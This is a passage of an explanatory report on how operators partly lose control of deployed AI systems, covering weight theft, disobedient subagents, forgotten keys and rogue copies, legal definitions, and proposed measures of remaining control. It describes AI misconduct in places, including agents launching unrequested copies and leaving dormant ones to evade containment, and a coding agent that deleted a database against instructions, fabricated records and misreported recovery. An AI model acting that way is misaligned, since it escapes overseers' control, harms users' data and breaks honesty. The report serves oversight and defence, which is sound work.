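# Degrees of partial control over a deployed AI system and how to measure them

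## What an operator controls, and how control can be lost in part

The operator of an AI system is the organisation that runs it and has the right to direct, change and stop it. The operator may or may not be the developer that trained the model. An operator has partial control when it can see, stop, change or revoke some parts of the system but not others. This is possible because a deployed system consists of files, machines, running programs, passwords and records, often held by several companies, and the operator can lose control of some of these while keeping control of the rest.

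Suppose an operator shuts down its AI service. Its engineers switch off the public site, end the running processes and cancel every access key on their list. The list omits one key, which a former employee issued for a trial on another company's cloud, where a copy of the model is still running. The operator controls the system in one sense, since nothing runs on its main servers. But anyone with the key can still use the copy, and nobody at the operator can see this happening. The operator could fix this in a minute if it knew about the key.

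The case is invented, but Zhu and Wang (2026) construct a similar, stricter one in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. An operator halts a long task, receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token that started the work and sees the local process exit. All three observations are true, but before the shutdown the task had placed a message in an outside provider's queue and made a reservation there. A remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the transaction.

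In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) conclude that control "is not a binary state". They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and hold that any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. With the old key, the operator controls its service but not its model.

### The parts of a deployed system and who holds them

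Everything else depends on the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. A developer usually keeps many saved versions of them, called checkpoints, including some from before safety training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The hardware requirement gives more protection for some models than for others. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest models with public weights, needed at least eight data-centre processors to run locally, while some small models could run on a personal computer.

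Servers load the weights and answer requests. An instance is one running use of a model, and thousands can run at once from the same weights. An agent is an instance that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell or a browser. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a "scaffold" that supplies tools and memory. These parts can run in different places, such as the model in a developer's data centre and the harness on a customer's laptop. A subagent is an agent that another agent has started or directs.

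The last two things to control are credentials and stored data. A credential is an API key, token, password or account that grants access to a model or to another system. (An API is the interface through which other programs send requests.) Stored data include prompts, outputs, logs and whatever agents have saved for later use. Who holds all this depends on how users get access to the model.

| Part | Developer's own API | Cloud provider's service | Open weights |
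|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Developer | Developer; the cloud provider hosts a copy | Anyone who downloads them |
| Servers | Developer | Cloud provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| Agents and subagents | Usually the customer | Usually the customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Credentials for the model | Developer issues them, customer keeps them | Cloud provider issues them, customer keeps them | None needed |
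| Stored prompts and outputs | Developer and customer | Cloud provider and customer | Whoever runs the copy |

Control over a hosted model can be split between the host, the developer and the customer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS runs the servers, and developers cannot access the accounts that hold their models (AWS, *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*). For two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the developer, Anthropic, makes human review a condition of access. AWS therefore keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them (AWS, *Data retention*). AWS can also suspend customers (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). Customers who protect a customised model with their own encryption key can withdraw Bedrock's access to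 that key at any time (AWS, *Encryption of custom models*).

A second product offers the same models but divides the roles differently. Anthropic runs the servers and, according to AWS's comparison of the two products, manages the usage limits, while AWS checks the credentials. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes this arrangement from the developer's side. An investigator who knows only that "Claude on AWS" was involved does not yet know which company to ask for the logs.

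Customers can also run a model on their own machines without holding usable weights. In a design NVIDIA publishes, the developer delivers encrypted weights, and a key-release service checks that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software before it lets the machine decrypt them in protected memory. The developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and sees neither inputs nor outputs. Ordinary open weights lack this protection. Solaiman and colleagues list stable access to an unchanging version, with no outside dependency, among the benefits of running a model locally. This also means the developer cannot alter the copy.

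Even a developer that runs everything itself sees some uses more clearly than others. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts outside customers, whose access is metered, logged and limited, with staff, who in some cases may rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools. It also notes that inside a company, one AI system may decide which others to invoke, with little human oversight.

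### Four powers over each part

An operator may have up to four powers over each part. Seeing a part means knowing that it exists and what it is doing. Stopping it means ending what it is doing now. Changing it means altering how it behaves from now on, for instance by retraining the weights, rewriting an agent's instructions or narrowing a key's permissions. Revoking it means taking away a person's or a program's ability to use it again.

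Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sight belongs to sensing, and the other three powers are forms of intervention. An operator that can intervene but cannot see, as with the forgotten key, does not know when to intervene. An operator may also watch a stolen model operating on a public website without being able to intervene.

Zhu and Wang show why stopping a process should be distinguished from revoking its authority. After a process exits, its authority may survive in a queue, a scheduled job or a credential that it passed on. Revoking a token disables that token, but other credentials derived from it may still work, and so may a job that another company accepted earlier and that no longer checks the token. In the common protocols for agents, a cancellation message is a request that the remote side tries to carry out, so it does not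 prove that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang tried combinations of these measures in a small test suite. Neither cancelling a task nor retiring the authority at its source prevented an action that the task had already scheduled. Adding a barrier at the receiving end blocked the action. The tests involved no real outside provider, so they show how the problem can arise but not how often it occurs.

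The table below applies the four powers to five situations.

| Situation | See | Stop | Change | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the operator's own server, in its logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working key that nobody remembers | No | Only by closing the whole service behind it | Once found | Once found |
| Job that another company has accepted | If that company reports it | On request | No | The key, but perhaps not the job |
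| Encrypted weights on a customer's machine (the developer's powers) | Not the inputs or outputs | Not directly | By sending a new version | By withholding the decryption key at the next start |
| Published weights | No | No | No | No |

An operator can revoke too much. In Zhu and Wang's example, the remote worker also serves a second customer, whose authority is still valid, so an operator that deletes the worker to be safe destroys legitimate work. Their protocol therefore withdraws only the authority that came from the retired source. It also allows a shutdown check to return "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, so that a missing reply from a remote service never counts as success.

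### Four kinds of partial loss

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data, here mostly weights, out of the operator's systems. When weights leak, the operator immediately loses the power to revoke access to the copy, stop it or change it. An alarm may have recorded exactly what was taken and when, but the copy runs without a key that the operator could cancel. The operator can monitor the copy only for as long as it can observe the new holder. It keeps all four powers over the original, which runs as before, but it can hardly regain those it has lost over the copy by technical means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of open weights as irreversible and notes that users can more easily remove the safeguards of open-weight models. Both points also apply to a leak once copies spread. The police might seize a thief's disk, but this would not establish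 that it held the only copy.

The pattern is nearly reversed when a subagent acts outside its instructions. The operator first loses the power to change what the subagent does, because the subagent no longer follows the operator's directions. The operator may also be unable to see what the subagent does if no person knew that it existed. But the operator can often still stop the subagent by cutting off the servers and credentials it depends on. How much control remains depends largely on what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach". An organisation has this reach over a system in which it governs every agent, and loses it when its agents work in an environment shared with other organisations.

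Engineers can arrange for control to return to the operator by default. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a subagent's credentials depend on regular proof that its parent agent is still running. If the operator stops the parent, the subagents lose their access after a bounded delay, called the "zombie window". The bound depends on assumptions about timing and keys, and the scheme would do little against a disobedient parent that is still running. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers an arrangement in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks each request against the agent's permissions and carries out the operation itself. An operator could then cut off a subagent at the custodian without first finding the machine it runs on. Neither arrangement reverses actions the subagent has already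 taken.

With persistent credentials, the operator loses track of what is active but can still revoke it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) uses the term "orphaned AI identity" for agents and service accounts that stay active after their project has ended. It separately lists "shadow" agents, which staff set up outside any formal process and which therefore never appeared in a register. Losing track is the easiest of the four losses to reverse, because cancelling a credential once it is found restores control, except over any further credentials or jobs it has already produced. The difficulty is coverage, the share of a system's estimated copies, agents and credentials that the operator can account for. Credentials that expire automatically reduce the need for a complete list, and AWS advises customers to use temporary ones for this kind of access.

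Copies on unknown machines differ from leaked weights because they are running. A leaked file may sit unused on a disk, and an unauthorised copy may run without any file leaving the building. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models, uses "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The operator again loses the ability to see the system first, but whether it can regain its other powers depends on who owns the machine. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* separates copies inside the developer's data centre from copies on outside hardware. It suggests that copies inside may be harder to prevent, because limits on uploads can stop weights from leaving but don't affect a program that stays inside. They are easier to end, since the developer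 knows where the data centre is and can, at great expense, switch it all off. For a copy on outside hardware, the time to stop (the interval between the decision to halt a part and the end of its activity) depends on finding the machine and persuading or compelling its owner, and it may have no upper limit.

### Theft, the system's own actions and neglect

Each of these losses can happen in three ways. An outsider or a staff member may steal the weights or a key. The system may cause the loss through its own actions, as when an agent starts copies of itself that nobody asked for. Or the operator may neglect the system. Redwood Research's list of possible culprits covers all three, including the AI, rogue insiders, outside hackers, and employees who skip a safety step out of laziness or incompetence. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) found that as agents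 prove useful, their operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give away. An operator who becomes neglectful in this way may still have every sensor and switch in the control loop, but the decision-making between them has lapsed.

An indicator of lost control seldom identifies the cause. If a key starts being used at night from an unfamiliar address, a thief may have bought it, an agent may have found it in a shared folder and used it to finish a task, or it may belong to a forgotten nightly script written by an engineer who has since left. A check that flags such traffic can have high sensitivity, meaning a high probability of detecting a problem that exists, without distinguishing between these causes. It will also have a false-positive rate, the probability of reporting a problem that does not exist,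 because an authorised job recently moved to a new server looks the same. The causes can also combine, since a key that one employee forgot is available to both agents and thieves.

Cancelling the key ends that use of it, but the operator's next step depends on who or what was using it. A thief may hold other keys and will probably change behaviour after noticing the cancellation, so the operator has reason to investigate quietly before cancelling the key. If an agent was responsible, any other instance running from the same weights may do the same on a similar task, and new keys alone will not prevent that. A forgotten script gives no reason to suspect anyone, but it is evidence that the register of keys is incomplete, so the operator should expect to find more unregistered keys.

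## How researchers and laws grade loss of control

Whether a forgotten key or a subagent that doesn't follow instructions counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. A policy practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that the term remains "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, it applies even to a chatbot that bypasses one safeguard. Researchers and legislators have responded by setting a minimum threshold for what counts, grading the events above it, or both.

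### Where loss of control begins

The strictest definition in wide use sets a single threshold. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, reserved the term "loss of control" for general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed the last condition to say that regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The new wording makes clear that the term covers cases in which people know how to regain control but could do so only at enormous expense.

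*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response plan on whether recovery is "costly" or "impossible". When recovery is extremely costly, governments need three classes of containment measures of increasing severity, ranging from closer monitoring and isolating particular machines to shutting down power and production. No response plan helps if recovery is impossible, and only earlier preparation could have made a difference.

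Both editions of the Safety Report count a system as a loss of control only if it is outside *anyone's* control. A thief who runs stolen weights controls them, so on a literal reading the theft doesn't qualify unless the thief also loses control, even if the developer never gets the copy back.

The Safety Report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises active loss as an AI system behaving in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss as people delegating important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the system. These forms match two of the causes of partial loss, the system's own actions and neglect, but the distinction again omits theft.

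The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a much lower threshold. Its definition covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in full in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that this definition could already apply to everyday failures. They cite two cases, neither of which comes near the Safety Report's threshold: a coding agent that deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought goods when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

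### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues propose degrees to bridge this gap. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* they place events on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more and halting the process it has already started. There are three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
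- **Bounded Loss of Control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict Loss of Control** is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

Only the Bounded and Strict degrees count as loss of control in their scheme.

To see where published scenarios fall, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions. Twelve described an outcome specific enough to price. The team took economic impact as a proxy for both axes, using existing estimates for half the scenarios and rough calculations for the rest. They then converted each sum to an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100:

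score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. In 2011, US agencies set the loss at which a cyberattack on data became a national-level event, and the boundary is that figure adjusted for inflation. The table lists the twelve estimates and their scores, calculated from the formula.

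| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit copies of an AI steal money | Sum stolen | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful | One year of extra US medical costs | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| AI systems impose blackouts | Three months of unmet electricity demand | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Military AI escalates a US–China confrontation | Forecasts for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
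| A security AI locks out administrators | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An escaped AI helps terrorists make bioweapons | Cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down an automated economy | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI releases a lethal virus | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of two estimates | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

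Eight scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer from the empty category that "loss of control" does not refer to small events. But they had chosen works about the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to discuss events as small as a deleted database, so the category may be empty only because of that choice.

The placement of the scenarios does not determine the boundaries either. The widest gap, where costs jump from $6.3 billion to $2.26 trillion, lies inside the Bounded category rather than between two categories. The four Strict scenarios share one figure because they share one outcome, so they amount to a single data point. Stix and colleagues say that none of the boundaries is exact and that the upper one is illustrative.

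A more serious problem is that they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both axes and the second axis adds no information. Some estimates also leave out most of the duration that persistence is meant to measure. The economic shutdown causes "decades of economic dislocation" in the original scenario, but its estimate covers only three years. The email assistant causes damage over years, but its estimate covers only one year.

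The two scenarios with the lowest estimated costs are the most instructive about partial control. In one, an AI hacks into other computers, runs illicit copies of itself there and steals billions of dollars. The estimate includes the stolen money but assigns no cost to the copies. The email assistant scenario scores higher, although nothing in it prevents the makers from switching the assistant off. A stolen checkpoint that nobody has misused yet would be even harder to place. It has caused little harm, so it looks like a Deviation, but it is not easy to contain. It belongs in the low-severity, high-persistence corner of the graph, where there are no scenarios and the degrees have no clear meaning.

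### Whether the means of control still work

Control can also be assessed by what an operator needs, rather than by the damage done. Chin and colleagues add three requirements to the loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The operator must be able to set and reset goals, it must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way ("requisite variety"), and the subsystems' goals must fit those of the whole. An operator with one engineer to stop ten thousand agents might have accurate sensors and a working off switch, but too little capacity to use them in time. Chin and colleagues also hold that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough, and that a loss at a low level need not spread upwards. For example, an operator that cannot direct one subagent may still be able to shut down the service.

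Barrett and colleagues reach a similar view from safety engineering. They use STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a process within set limits. In STPA, its method of analysis, the analyst looks for cases where the controller fails to take a necessary action, takes an unnecessary one, acts at the wrong time, or continues an action for too long or too short a time. The analyst then looks for the cause, which may be a poor rule for choosing actions, faulty feedback, a command that never takes effect, or a mistaken understanding of the process.

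This account fits the small cases well. In the case of the forgotten key, the operator has a mistaken picture of the process because their list is missing an entry, so nobody takes the necessary action. In Zhu and Wang's example of a cancelled task, the feedback is accurate but incomplete, because it covers only the operator's own machines. Operators can also have only nominal power to stop a system. Barrett and colleagues describe operators who know that they should shut a system down but will not, because their revenue or services depend on it.

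Barrett and colleagues also explain how control can weaken before an incident occurs. Staff grow complacent after a long run without accidents, or their picture of the system goes out of date, and several weaknesses build up until some event exposes them together. Regular audits and checks on every change can find these weaknesses earlier. This gradual weakening is a good reason to look for partial loss of control, but STPA does not measure it, because it lists ways to fail without scoring them. Barrett and colleagues analyse only the simplest arrangement, a human controller and a process that contains an AI. They leave out interactions among agents and people who deliberately subvert control, which excludes most cases of theft or of subagents directing one another. Their worked example, an agent that monitors chats for bomb threats, is hypothetical.

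### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence services developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. They write for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In their terms, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of it. They list seven indicators:

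- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned. Missing or inconsistent reasoning traces are one sign.
- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** seeking access, permissions or outside help beyond what the operator allows. Unusual API calls and unexpected network connections can reveal it.
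- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is not the intended one.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing alignment in use. Unlogged changes to a model are one sign.

Indications together determine a warning level from 0 to 5. This level, rather than any single indicator, is supposed to prompt proportionate safeguards, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave to later publications. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed and harm is occurring at scale.

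The levels fit the case of the deleted database only loosely. After deleting the data, the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the original. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find deception, self-preservation and scheming in the case. Those three indicators, along with concealment and harm, match Level 4. But they also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2, and it is unclear from the wording whether an event must meet all the conditions of a level. Stix and colleagues class the same event as a Deviation, which they do not count as loss of control.

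All seven indicators concern an AI system's behaviour. Copying weights to an outside server would count if the model did it, but not if an employee did. A forgotten key would not count either.

### Legal definitions and reporting duties

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, ties most of its incident reporting to physical harm. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

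- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

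The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The kinds of incident that count include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Act does not define loss of control.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, not to operators that only run somebody else's model.

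Legislators deliberately required actual harm. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". A developer that discovers the theft of its weights therefore need not report it as a critical safety incident if nobody has been hurt. Only the provision on deception covers a loss of control before it causes damage, and it requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

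The EU Code defines loss of control separately from its reporting duties. The definition lists abilities that an operator may lose, and two of them, to modify and to shut down a system, are close to the powers to change and stop it. The list does not include the ability to see what a system does. The definition also leaves unclear whether an operator has lost control if it loses these abilities over one copy but keeps them over all the others. Stix and colleagues argue against a broad reading, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

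The Code requires a report only after a serious incident. Companies that sign it must report the incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives a limit of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The theft of a model's weights would most naturally count as such a breach, even if it injured no one, so the Code requires a report of this kind of partial loss much sooner than SB 53 does.

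### Harm, recoverability and what the operator still holds

The table applies these definitions to four partial losses of control that have not yet caused serious harm. The EU Code column applies the Code's definition of loss of control literally and does not cover its reporting duties.

| Partial loss | Safety Report 2026 | Apollo degrees | Warning framework | SB 53 incident | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
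| A person steals weights | No, the thief controls them | No clear place | No | No | Yes, for the stolen copy |
| A subagent ignores instructions until the operator stops it | No | Deviation | Yes, if it shows an indicator | Only under the deception provision | Yes |
| A forgotten key still works | No | No harm to grade | No | No | Doubtful |
| An agent starts a copy on an unknown machine | If recovery is extremely costly or impossible | No clear place | Yes | Only under the deception provision | Yes |

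Most of these schemes grade harm or the difficulty of recovery, and the warning framework grades the spread of certain behaviours. None grades how much of a system the operator still controls. Suppose one operator can account for 990 of its 1,000 agents and another for only 400 of its 1,000, and neither has suffered any harm. The second is in a much worse position, but the harm-based scales would grade them the same. A fully controlled system can also do enormous damage if its operator has chosen a bad goal, so severe harm doesn't always mean that control was lost.

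These scales are reasonable for their own purpose. A government deciding whether to shut down a network needs to know the likely damage, and the operator's coverage is at best a clue to that. But an operator or auditor who wants to discover a loss of control before it does damage needs a different measure. The EU wording and the safety-engineering account come closest to providing one, because they name the abilities and connections that must work. Neither includes a way to count how many parts of the system those abilities and connections still work for, and any formula for partial control would need one.

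### The case for a single threshold

A serious argument against counting parts is that whoever has one copy of the weights has the whole model and can make more. An operator that loses one copy out of a thousand therefore loses more than a thousandth of its control over what people can do with the model. If the lost copy can cause a catastrophe, keeping control of the other 999 does not make up for it. Bollinger and colleagues note that the early literature on AI safety mostly framed loss of control this way, with a sufficiently capable system either remaining under human control or not.

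Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile AI system under containment may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, and these could restart when the authorities relax their measures. If containment misses even one copy, it might have to begin again. The authorities could therefore find almost all the copies and still know very little about the remaining danger.

The argument is strongest for a highly capable system that can keep itself running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. A copy also needs machines, electricity and network connections, which Gruetzemacher's containment measures remove. Better security can move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly". Whether one lost copy crosses the threshold therefore depends partly on what else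 people still control. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when it happened. An operator that waits for a clear crossing may notice it too late.

Under the threshold argument, a percentage alone is not enough. An operator that accounts for 999 of 1,000 copies has 99.9% coverage whether the missing copy is a crashed instance or a stolen checkpoint. It would have to separately report any copy it cannot recover, however high the percentage.

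## How partial control could be put into numbers

Control engineers have a yes-or-no test of whether they can control a system, and a graded measure of how much effort it takes. Both start from a description of the system's state as a list of numbers, x, which changes at each step according to the equation

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

Here u is the controller's input, the matrix B gives the input's direct effect on each number, and the matrix A gives the effect of the numbers on one another. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from rest to any state. To test this with Rudolf Kalman's rank condition, the engineer sets the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on side by side and checks whether the combined matrix has full rank, which means that the inputs can push the state in every direction.

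Suppose a machine has two arms, each with its own motor. One volt moves the left arm by a centimetre and the right arm by a millimetre. The machine passes Kalman's test because the controller can put both arms anywhere. But moving the right arm by a centimetre takes ten volts. Energy grows with the square of the input, so this uses 100 times as much energy as moving the left arm the same distance.

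Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, call the yes-or-no notion "qualitative" and measure the energy instead. They use a matrix called the controllability Gramian, W, which adds up the effects of inputs over time. The least energy that brings the system to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x. For the two arms, W has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so the two energies are the inverses, 1 and 100.

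The difference can be far larger. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a chain of nodes in which the controller moves only the first node and each node passes on half of what it receives. A chain of any length passes Kalman's test, but each extra node quadruples the energy needed to move the last one. In a chain of ten, moving the last node takes about 262,000 times as much energy as moving the first. They also show that for a large class of stable networks, the energy stays constant only if the number of control nodes grows in proportion to the network. An operator that adds agents without adding on-call staff may have a similar problem.

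The equations don't apply directly to a deployed AI service, because nobody has the matrices A and B for one. Using them also requires a complete list of the system's parts, which an operator often lacks after a partial loss of control. The distinction between having a power and being able to use it within acceptable limits still applies, but the limits are on hours, staff and collateral damage instead of volts.

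### Existing standards and scores

The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system is in an "out of control state" if it is unsafe and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. The specification defines the "cost of control" as the resources spent, including time and energy, together with any outside effects, and it has a clause on levels of controllability. But the two conditions cover only what a system can do, not what a particular operator knows. The copy behind a forgotten key could meet both, because anyone who used the key could see its state and have it carry out instructions.

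*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the features of deployed agents, including whether users can stop an agent, watch what it does and withdraw an approval. These entries describe a product's controls, but not how many running agents those controls still work on.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, comes closest to a number for the control that remains. The proposal is a "Control Quality Score" for military AI agents, which runs from 0 to 1 and changes during a mission. It has six components:

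- how closely the agents' reading of their instructions matches what the operator meant;
- how much their behaviour changes after a correction;
- how closely their beliefs match the operator's assessment;
- how much remains of a budget for irreversible actions;
- how recently the agents and the operator synchronised;
- what share of the agents respond and behave consistently.

The score equals the lowest of the six values. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they may take no autonomous actions at all. Sahoo demonstrates the score on an invented mission with eight surveillance drones, so it is unknown whether the score would track control in practice. Calculating the share of responsive agents also requires knowing how many agents there are, which a commander can tell from the number of drones that took off, but an operator with unregistered copies doesn't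 know the total.

### Four measures of remaining control

No published index appears to measure how much of a deployed AI system its operator still controls. The table lists four measures, proposed here, that could fill part of the gap. Nobody has validated the set on a real deployment, but some of its components are well established.

| Measure | Definition | What is already established |
|---|---|---|
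| Coverage | Parts the operator can account for, divided by the estimated total | Statistical methods for estimating the total |
| Time to detect | From the start of unauthorised activity to the operator's first noticing it | A familiar measure in computer security |
| Time to stop | From the decision to halt a part to the end of its activity | ISO/IEC counts time as a cost of control |
| Share of access revoked | Credentials that no longer work, divided by all those that should no longer work | No standard form |

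Coverage needs a separate figure for each kind of part, since an operator may know about all of its servers but few of its keys. A register entry should count only if somebody has recently confirmed that it is correct. Otherwise an operator could raise its coverage by keeping outdated entries.

Time to detect is biased in favor of careless operators because an operator can calculate it only for events it eventually discovers. If an operator notices six of ten intrusions within a day and never learns of the other four, its average is under a day. Even for a discovered event, investigators must reconstruct the start time from logs, as in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. Planned tests avoid both problems because the tester records the start time and counts an unnoticed test as a failure instead of leaving it out of the average. For example, a tester can use a decoy key and wait to see whether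 anyone reacts. Sahoo's framework includes a similar test of the power to change agents, in which the operator occasionally sends small, harmless corrections that the agents cannot distinguish from routine commands.

Time to stop should be measured until the activity ends, not until a screen confirms the cancellation. Zhu and Wang's halted task, which left a message in another company's queue, had a short time to stop according to the operator's records, but the actual time may have been very long. The slowest part matters more than the typical one, so an operator should report the longest time and list anything still running. Neither the time to notice a problem nor the time to stop includes the time people take to decide. If staff notice a problem after six hours, argue for three and then stop the agent in ten minutes, the agent has been active for more than nine hours, but the two measures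 add up to little more than six. Chin and colleagues include actions at the wrong time among the ways intervention fails, and a slow decision can cause this failure even when the off switch works.

The measured share of access revoked depends on how many of the relevant keys the operator knows about. Suppose an operator knows of 100 keys that should no longer work and has confirmed that 95 of them don't, which gives a share of 95%. If there are another 25 such keys it doesn't know about, the confirmed share is 76%. The operator should confirm each revocation by trying to use the key, because a register may list a key as cancelled while another company's server still accepts it.

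### Estimating how many parts are missing

Both coverage and the share of access revoked need an estimate of parts that nobody has listed. Ecologists faced this problem with fish and birds, and they solved it by taking two samples and counting the animals that turned up in both. The method is called capture-recapture. If one list has M members, another has C, and R members are on both, the estimated total is

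N = M × C / R

Suppose an operator's billing records list 60 running instances of a model, a network scan finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The scan found 30 of the 60 billed instances, or half. If it also found half of the unbilled instances, its 50 instances are half of the total, so there are about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different instances. Coverage is therefore about 80%, and about 20 instances are missing from both lists.

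With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples (found, for example, in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*) gives a total of 99. The usual formula for the variance of this estimate gives a 95% interval from about 84 to 115, so coverage could be between 70% and 95%.

The same medical study lists four assumptions behind the method. The population must be closed, the analyst must be able to match cases reliably between lists, the lists must not depend on each other, and every case must have the same probability of appearing on a given list. An operator's data could easily violate all four. Instances start and stop within minutes, so the billing records and the scan must refer to the same moment. Billing records may identify an instance by account number and the scan by network address.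 If the analyst fails to match five of the 30 instances on both lists, the estimate rises from 100 to 120.

Dependence between the lists causes more serious errors. An instance that an engineer starts with the company's official deployment tool will probably appear in both the billing records and the scan, while one that an employee runs on a privately rented machine will appear in neither. If there are 40 of these private instances, the lists stay the same and the formula still gives 100, but the true total is 140 and coverage is 57%. Anyone who hides a copy will try to keep it off every list, so the estimate is least reliable in the cases that matter most.

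Algebra shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. In the example, 30 instances are only in the billing records, 20 are only in the scan and 30 are in both. Let θ be the odds that a billed instance appears in the scan, divided by the same odds for an unbilled instance. The number missing from both lists is then θ × 30 × 20 / 30, or 20θ.

| θ | Missing from both lists | Total | Coverage |
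|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (being on one list makes the other less likely) | 10 | 90 | 89% |
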